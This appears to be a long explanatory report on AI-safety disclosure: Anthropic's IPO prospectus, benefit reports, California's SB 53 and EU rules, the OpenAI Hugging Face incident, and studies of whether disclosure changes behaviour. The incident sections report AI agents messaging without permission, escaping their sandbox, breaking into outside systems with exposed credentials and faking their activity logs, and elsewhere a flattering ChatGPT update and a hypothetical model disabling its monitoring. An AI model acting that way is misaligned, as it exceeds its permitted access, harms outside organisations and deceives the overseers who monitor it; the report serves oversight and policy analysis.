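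Anthropic had a legal reason to tell investors about these break-ins, even though they would cost a company of its size very little. US courts have let investors sue companies that presented something as a mere possibility when it had already happened, as they did with Google's parent company over a privacy flaw. A company that warns that its models could act harmfully therefore takes a legal risk if it does not disclose that they already have. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is the company's judgement of its own models, and readers of the prospectus cannot test it.

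Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively or treat it worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It listed a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the possible return of export controls on its models. It still expected to continue its political advocacy. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had already suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company must balance their interests against a public purpose.

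### What Mowshowitz found understated

Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of IPOs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, came close to the opposite conclusion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he argues that the company tried to sound as normal as possible, downplayed its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He says existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) appears briefly and "only in the passive voice".

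Anthropic wrote that AI systems could threaten humanity, particularly if they were misused, copied, weaponised or "allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". It didn't specify who would allow this autonomy, although it is one of the few companies that decide how much the most capable systems get.

Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because Mills compares the filing with other prospectuses and Mowshowitz compares it with how dangerous he thinks the technology is. The filing does look mild by Mowshowitz's standard. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who took that figure seriously would hardly expect the filing to list this risk alongside the difficulty of retaining key staff.

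Mowshowitz also found information that may be more useful to an overseer than the warnings. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not. The company would accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with lasting, employee-level access), but would adopt the rest of a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did. Because a company has to explain to investors how it will make money, other readers can see which safety measures it would find hard to adopt.

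More such information should follow, since a listed company must keep reporting. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says he expects investors' questions to bring out much more than the law requires. He is probably right about subjects that affect the share price. But other subjects may go unreported. Under a 2023 SEC rule, listed companies have four business days to announce a cyberattack once they judge it material. The rule defines such incidents by the danger to the company's own systems and data, so it is unclear whether a company would have to announce that its model had broken into somebody else's computers.

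### The benefit report

Google included its motto "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the motto did not bind the company. A public benefit corporation writes its purpose into its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI Group are incorporated, requires such a company to report on how well it has promoted its purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The board must state its objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and its assessment of the results.

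Ebrahim describes this report as annual and public. Many other states require that, but section 366 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a report only every two years, and only to stockholders. A company can commit itself to more in its certificate or bylaws, such as annual publication or an outside standard. Ebrahim's description therefore fits OpenAI Group only if the company has committed to reporting both annually and publicly. Without those commitments, it could wait until October 2027, two years after the restructuring, and send the report only to its stockholders. Secrecy is harder for a listed company such as Anthropic, because anyone can buy a share and receive what the stockholders receive.

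The board also chooses the standard. It could, for instance, aim to publish a safety document with every new model and truthfully report complete success, even if the models had become more dangerous. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that people surrounded by colleagues who believe their work is good for humanity will even ask the right questions.

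Few people can sue over any of this. Delaware law lets stockholders sue over whether the directors balanced the competing interests, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the IPO price, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would have been enough. OpenAI Group has no listed shares, so its stockholders need the full 2%, which is worth almost $11 billion going by the value of the Foundation's stake at the end of 2025. Users, neighbours and others the company affects cannot sue under this provision. The provision covers the balancing but not the report, and the statute sets no fine for a company that fails to produce a report.

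In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the reports of about a hundred benefit corporations in states that required annual reports, and found that fewer than one in ten had complied. Most were small, young companies, and some may not have known about the duty, so the result is a poor guide to how companies with large legal departments would behave. It does show that a reporting duty achieves little when nobody checks compliance or penalises those who ignore it. Minnesota's rule is stronger because a company that does not file its report loses its status as a public benefit corporation.

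### The three documents compared

| | Form 990 | Prospectus | Delaware benefit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | The IRS and the public | Investors, though anyone may read it | Stockholders, unless the company commits to publishing it |
| Question answered | Does the charity deserve its tax exemption? | What should a buyer know about the shares? | Has the company promoted its purpose, by the board's own standards? |
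| Delay | About 11 to 22 months after a decision, in OpenAI's case | None until the company decides to list; Anthropic's draft then stayed confidential for 147 days | Up to two years between reports |
| Penalty for falsehood | Prosecution for knowingly signing a false return | Compensation for buyers; prison for deliberate falsehood | None specific to the report; fraud law applies if it deceives investors |

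Suppose an AI model switches off its own monitoring during an internal test, and engineers notice before it does any damage. Other developers would want to know within days, because their models might do the same. The company would have nowhere to report the event on Form 990. It would have to mention the event in a prospectus only if investors would consider it important, and in a benefit report only if the board had chosen a standard that counts such events.

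## Published safety plans and incident reports

Lawmakers designed tax filings and prospectuses to protect taxpayers and investors. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have laws that deal with catastrophic AI risks more directly. These laws rely on three kinds of document that people often confuse.

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. A model report describes what the developer found when it tested a particular model. An incident report describes something that went wrong.

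For example, a company might promise to test each new model for the ability to help make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that gives real help. That promise belongs in its framework, and the test results for its latest model belong in a model report. If a customer later gets dangerous instructions out of the model anyway, the company should write an incident report. Readers need the model report to learn whether the company ran the tests, and the incident report to learn about a failure after release.

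### Who must report what, and to whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, it targets companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that meet only the computing threshold have lighter duties. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

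| California's SB 53 | Safety framework | Model report | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must produce it | Large developers | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| Deadline | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | No later than the model's release | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |

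The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In an analysis of the bill, the California Assembly noted that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The California Legislature made these summaries confidential in late changes to the bill. Those changes also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

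The attorney general can seek a $1 million fine for each violation by a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Each fine would be less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

In the EU, the main reader of these documents is a regulator. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, and they also share their model reports with it. The Act also requires these developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A regulator may see details that a company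 would never publish, but outsiders then cannot check the regulator's assessment of them.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to document how they manage severe risks. Before the governor signed it, the bill defined incidents more broadly than SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reported that developers would have had to report an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if it had not yet hurt anyone. The final law resembles SB 53, which inspired it according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The earlier wording is therefore more useful as an alternative to California's rule than as a guide to New York's current one.

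### Trust, but verify

California's approach dates from September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The bill would have required leading AI companies to have yearly outside audits and a way to shut their models down. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

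A developer holds most of the evidence about its own frontier models, and the public can't hold it to account for risks that only the developer can see. The experts therefore argued that lawmakers should require companies to publish information, following clear standards. But companies write these documents themselves and benefit if the documents make their models look safe. Drawing on the history of consumer products and the energy industry, the experts argued that transparency is necessary for accountability but often isn't enough without verification, so somebody independent must be able to check safety claims.

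SB 53 does more to let companies design their own safety practices than to verify their claims. In their guide to implementing the law, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues describe it as doing both, with government bodies responsible for verification. But the law does not require outside audits. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to get better at evaluating models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

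Outsiders can check the simplest promises themselves, such as a promise to publish a document. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publish. The group could make this accusation without inside access, but it would probably not have noticed if OpenAI had published an assessment that left out a worrying test result.

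### What the frameworks promise

A large developer in California can be liable for breaking its own framework, so it matters how firm its promises are. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve developers.

The researchers adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance into 65 criteria. These covered how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. For each developer and criterion, the researchers gave a score, quoted the passages that supported it, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. They then weighted the 780 scores to get an overall percentage for each developer.

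Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that adopted all the best practices in the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so companies could do far better by copying one another. They had the most to gain in governance, where the best practices together scored 75% and the median developer scored 20%.

Most developers scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. They covered familiar dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks but described no process for finding new ones. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. They mostly addressed loss of control by describing research they hoped to do. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

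The percentages depend on SaferAI's criteria for a good framework, which one of the study's authors helped devise. They also measure only what companies wrote down. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a developer may follow good practices it never published or ignore good commitments it did publish. The 54% figure is harder to dismiss, because at least one developer has already put each of the practices it counts in writing.

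Most developers also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development. SB 53 gives them a reason to keep doing so, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise to stop training at a defined danger level, while a promise only to consider stopping is almost impossible to break. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

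Companies can also go back on firm promises. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain danger levels. SB 53 doesn't forbid this, but it now requires large developers to publish their reasons.

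### What model reports miss

Each model report covers a single model, and developers usually write it when they release that model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026) argued that these reports therefore miss the extent to which developers are handing their own research over to AI agents. The agents do part of the work, review other agents' work and increasingly help decide what to do next.

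The evidence comes from figures that companies chose to publish. AI leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that AI does most of a task from a broad request while people supervise. By November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work. Each company uses its own measure, so readers can't compare the two, and either company could stop publishing.

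Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people read between one in a million and one in two million of all records. Software reads many of the others, so this small share doesn't prove that the review is poor. The number of serious problems that both the software and the people miss would be more useful to know, but the researchers found no published test of the human reviewers.

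Pistillo and colleagues propose hiding deliberate flaws in AI agents' work and counting how many go undetected. US airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Companies would also report how long people take to handle a flagged problem and which decisions they reserve for humans. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested monitors for both OpenAI and Anthropic and could gain work from such a rule. Still, anyone can confirm the reporting gap by reading a model report.

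California requires developers to summarise, confidentially, their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries need not reveal how much of a developer's research AI agents run or how well people supervise them.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI never intended to release the model responsible for most of its loss of control in 2026, so SB 53 did not require a model report on it. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents exchanged messages without permission and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, mainly to find answers to the test. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the UN-mandated Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

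Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Next Web reported the June alert, which appears in OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call let the evaluation continue |
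| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI's security team opens an incident and starts repairs |
| 8 July | After the repairs, agents regain internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having stopped the attack, reports it publicly |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
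| 21 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI's staff noticed the problem early, but the company didn't tell the public until eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. During that time, the people who had seen the warning signs and the people with the power to act on them did not share what they knew. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that the agents had built a message board or understand why their messages mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, fixed it and let the evaluations resume.

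Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI is less critical of itself but concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says that it found out from its own alert of 19 July and that it notified Hugging Face. Even by that account, OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

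### Which reporting duties applied

California did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to state officials. The state's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. There are no reports that the Hugging Face attack injured anyone.

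The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer must report this even if no one is injured, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

KQED's report that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running seems hasty, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive the company. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to an investigation by the research nonprofit METR described by Mission Local. Whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", but an official could reasonably have decided otherwise.

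European law had a different gap. The duty to report serious incidents begins when a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web points out, and OpenAI had kept the main model for internal research. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, the duty might have covered that model's part in the incident, but not the unreleased model's larger part.

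New York's earlier wording would probably have covered the whole incident, because it counted events that increased the risk of critical harm, including autonomous behaviour by a model. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered it too.

Even a broader reporting duty would have helped only if the OpenAI team, or whoever it told, had recognised the event as reportable. If the team had noticed the agents' internet access as late as 31 May, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 15 June, 25 days before agents began using Hugging Face accounts. A rule triggered by a plain fact, such as an agent getting outside the network its developer confined it to, would be easier to apply than one that requires a judgement about catastrophe.

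Such a rule would produce more reports of harmless events. The attorney general alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An agency with a few specialists could read 80 reports, but not the roughly 100,000 records that Anthropic's monitors flag each week. A rule that counted every suspicious action would therefore make the serious cases hard to find.

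### What the companies disclosed afterwards

No authority had required a report, so the companies decided what to reveal. OpenAI acted fairly quickly once it realised its models were involved. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models had carried out the attack and that it had reduced their safeguards for the test. A week later, it added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations.

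Neither statement mentioned that staff had seen warning signs in May. OpenAI made this public on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

OpenAI also says it now requires monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company made the estimate after learning what to look for, and the team would still have had to act on the alert. Pistillo and colleagues describe another incident that OpenAI disclosed,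 in which a monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it scanned about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. That is about one in 35,000 transcripts, so staff who read only a sample could miss every case.

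In July, KQED warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had no such failures. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any at the time, though Meta has since disclosed incidents too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Both points are reasons to report incidents to a shared body, even when they look minor to the company involved.

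In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, had also asked the state to strengthen SB 53. According to a summary the Governor of California (2025) published when he signed SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, which the legislature can then accept or ignore.

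## When publication changes behaviour

Disclosure prevents harm only through what happens after publication. The information must be true, and someone who can act on it must read it. Their action must then put enough pressure on the organisation to make it safer, although the organisation could instead just make its figures look better.

Suppose a city makes restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. A diner sees a C and eats next door, so the owner loses money and cleans the kitchen. The scheme fails if inspectors give everybody an A, if the grade sits in a file at city hall, or if there is no other restaurant nearby. It also fails if the restaurant is so popular that the owner never notices the lost customers, or if the owner cleans only the surfaces that inspectors check.

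In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil analysed eighteen American and international policies of this kind, including corporate accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. They concluded that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive", because the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who might use it. The Transparency Policy Project, which the three founded at Harvard, adds that disclosure tends to work only when people use the new facts in decisions they already make every day. Diners see the card while choosing where to eat, but hardly anyone reads a safety framework before using ChatGPT.

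### Mines and press releases

Mine safety records offer an unusually clean test of whether it matters who reads a document, because they were already public when Congress required companies to include them in financial reports. In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress then required mine owners registered with the SEC to report serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their financial reports, whether or not investors would consider them material. US companies also had to announce any "imminent danger order" from an inspector within four business days. The federal mine safety agency had posted the same records online since 2000, but its website ranked about 54,500th in the country for traffic and often listed a mine under a subsidiary whose parent company was hard to identify.

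*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare 2,726 mines whose owners had to disclose safety citations in their financial reports with 23,533 whose owners did not. After the rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% in the first group relative to the second. The fall in injuries is better evidence that safety improved, because inspectors might hesitate to write a citation that will appear in a financial report.

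Public anger about the disaster is a less likely explanation for the improvement, because the two groups had followed similar trends for a decade and had reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that applied to all mines and also followed fatal accidents. Investors noticed the new reports. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when a company announced an imminent danger order, and mutual funds cut their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. The safety improvements also reduced coal mines' output per hour worked, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

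Press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in the US, have an even larger effect. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection exceeded a threshold, $40,000 in most regions, but it did not make the threshold public. A factory fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, except that it is far more likely to appear in the local newspaper. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity.

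After a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at others in the same sector within five kilometres. Serious accidents also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), conservatively put the figure at 40 or more, so the exact number deserves little weight, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

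The effect of a press release varied from place to place. According to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, employers improved only where unions were strong, probably because organised workers could use the publicity to demand safer conditions. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) also reported larger effects in places with strong local newspapers.

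### A famous result in dispute

For years the best-known success of disclosure was the display of hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles restaurants. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their grades. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants before and after the change. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. An A brought in 5% more revenue than a B, whereas scores had not affected revenue before diners could see them. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

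Every step of the argument seemed to hold, and Fung and colleagues treated the cards as a model for other policies. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that in 61% of the adoption debates it identified, officials and commentators had cited the fall in illness.

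Ho and colleagues then extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before the cards appeared, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they got the same apparent effect.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but conceded that the decline in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. That is possible for 1998, but it cannot explain a decline that began four years before the rule. The evidence that the cards prevented illness now looks weak.

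Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. However, scores can improve without any change in the kitchens if the inspectors who award them become more lenient. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho, covered more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

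Diners respond to scores they see when choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. Posting the city's existing scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions there by a further 9%, and a restaurant that had received a warning became less likely to earn another.

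### Better figures, worse results

Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied the first publication of the figures, in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and the share prices of companies in the inventory fell. Sanders used house prices to show that additional data published later in the inventory changed what households believed about local pollution.

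Companies later reported large cuts in their emissions, and the inventory became a standard example of successful disclosure. But Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, pointed out that the research behind this reputation consisted mainly of share-price studies. A fall in a company's share price shows that investors noticed its pollution, but not whether its factories then polluted less.

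The companies also supplied the figures themselves. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops in emissions did not always show up in the readings. A company under pressure to report lower emissions can install filters or change how it estimates them, and readers of the inventory cannot tell which it did.

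Publishing accurate figures can also do harm. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992, the year Pennsylvania started to publish both. Analysts adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon knows things about a patient that no database records. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very ill ones, of whom 15% die. The surgeon's overall death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away the very ill patients, the rate drops to 1%. But if 30% of those patients die without surgery, nearly seven of the 100 patients die instead of nearly four.

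Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements, but they counted only patients who had the operation, and surgeons can choose whom to operate on. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) followed about 1.8 million elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had the operation, so surgeons' choices couldn't affect who was counted.

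Relative to other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier, as measured by their use of hospitals in the year before surgery, which fell by around 4 or 5%. Surgeons performed more bypasses, and all the additional operations were on healthier patients. Among sicker patients, readmissions with heart failure rose by about two percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by half a percentage point from 5.5%. Hospital spending also rose. The report cards helped more of the severely ill reach teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues judged that they left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

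AI developers have similar opportunities. A developer that must publish how often its models give dangerous help can make the models safer, but it can also drop the tests they fail or train them on the test questions. Having an outsider choose the tests, and including models that the developer never releases, would be the equivalent of following every heart attack patient.

### What carries over to rare catastrophes

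These researchers could detect changes of 10 or 20% because they counted many thousands of ordinary events, but disasters are too rare for that. Christensen and colleagues cite a count of five American mining disasters between 2000 and 2014. If the reporting rule cut disasters by 13%, as it did injuries, we would expect an average of 4.35 over the next fifteen years instead of five. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about two in either direction, so we could not tell from the record whether the rule had worked, and for AI there is no earlier count to compare with.

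Fewer injuries do not necessarily mean fewer disasters, because a company can prevent falls and cuts without checking the relief valves that help prevent explosions. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, a review panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from explosions.

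The public also has less power over catastrophic risks than over restaurant hygiene. Diners can avoid food poisoning from a dirty restaurant by eating elsewhere. A mass boycott of ChatGPT would cost OpenAI money, but each person who stopped using it would remain just as exposed if one of OpenAI's models helped to start an epidemic.

Workers are a more promising source of pressure. Johnson's results suggest that employers respond when publicity reaches people whose anger could hurt the business. AI researchers are scarce, rival employers are eager to hire them, and a catastrophe would harm them like everyone else. But many own shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to stay quiet.

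Disasters also change behaviour, but only after the harm is done. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a mining disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80%. Productivity fell by 11%, a loss worth about two and a half times the estimated value of the added safety. If that estimate is right, the mines went from investing too little in safety to investing too much.

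Near misses are the closest thing AI developers have to a frequent, measurable harm. OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is enough to show a trend. But a company that must publish this count can reduce it by monitoring less. The count would be more informative if the company also published the share of its agents' activity that it monitors and the share of deliberately planted faults that its monitors catch.

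### How AI developers have responded

AI companies can react quickly to publicity when users can see the fault. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with almost anything they wrote. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release. In an account it published that May, the company promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Users needed no special access to recognise the problem, and they could easily switch to a rival chatbot.

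News about one developer can also prompt another to look for the same fault, much as OSHA's press releases affected neighbouring workplaces. In a single case, Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face attack and found break-ins that its routine checks had missed.

Public ratings have a more mixed record. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, largely because companies gave the researchers information they had not published before. It fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, partly because the researchers had changed some questions, which made the test harder, and added companies that scored badly, such as xAI. The fall still suggests that companies did not sustain their early gains. Bommasani and colleagues,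 some of whom also work on the index, had told California in June 2025 that the industry had no settled norms for transparency and remained opaque in key areas.

Safety ratings seem to have had less effect. The Future of Life Institute began grading AI companies in 2024, and none had earned better than a C+ by the end of 2025. Bad grades evidently didn't stop four leading developers from weakening or dropping their promises to pause dangerous work. Customers choose a model mostly for what it can do, though a company might lose some of them over a poor grade. The companies with the best grades have also made some of the most capable models.

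### The people who read filings

Most people will never read a Form 990 or a model report. They rely on journalists, researchers and watchdog groups to find the important details and explain why they matter. For example, a professor and a software developer drew attention to a change in the wording of OpenAI's mission, and a small nonprofit noticed that risk assessments were missing from the company's releases.

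Few people are paid for the time this work takes. According to the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's study, the troubles of local newspapers could make even OSHA's press releases, which already explain the violations, less effective.

Criticising a large company can also create legal work for the critic. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI, during its legal fight with co-founder Elon Musk, had sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. One was the Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. A subpoena can be a legitimate way to gather evidence, but a group with a handful of staff may have to choose between answering one and reading the next model report.

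Readers of filings can have their own interests. The New York Times, which obtained the OpenAI Foundation's latest tax filing, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. News Corp, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, sells OpenAI the right to use its articles. The Future of Life Institute grades companies and campaigned to pause their most advanced work. These interests don't make a factual report wrong, and a hostile reader may read a filing more closely than a neutral one. Such interests matter more for grades, because a grade depends on what the grader chooses to count.

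Lack of access is harder to overcome than lack of money, because only someone who has seen the tests can tell when a published report leaves out an alarming result.

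## Outside evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

Independent checking means letting people who gain nothing from a particular answer examine an organisation's evidence. Suppose a carmaker claims its brakes are safe. An outside laboratory can measure the car's stopping distance on a wet track. An auditor can compare the factory's inspection records with a written standard. After a crash, investigators can take the wreck apart to find out why the brakes failed. An engineer at the factory can tell the authorities that somebody altered the inspection records, which the others might never discover.

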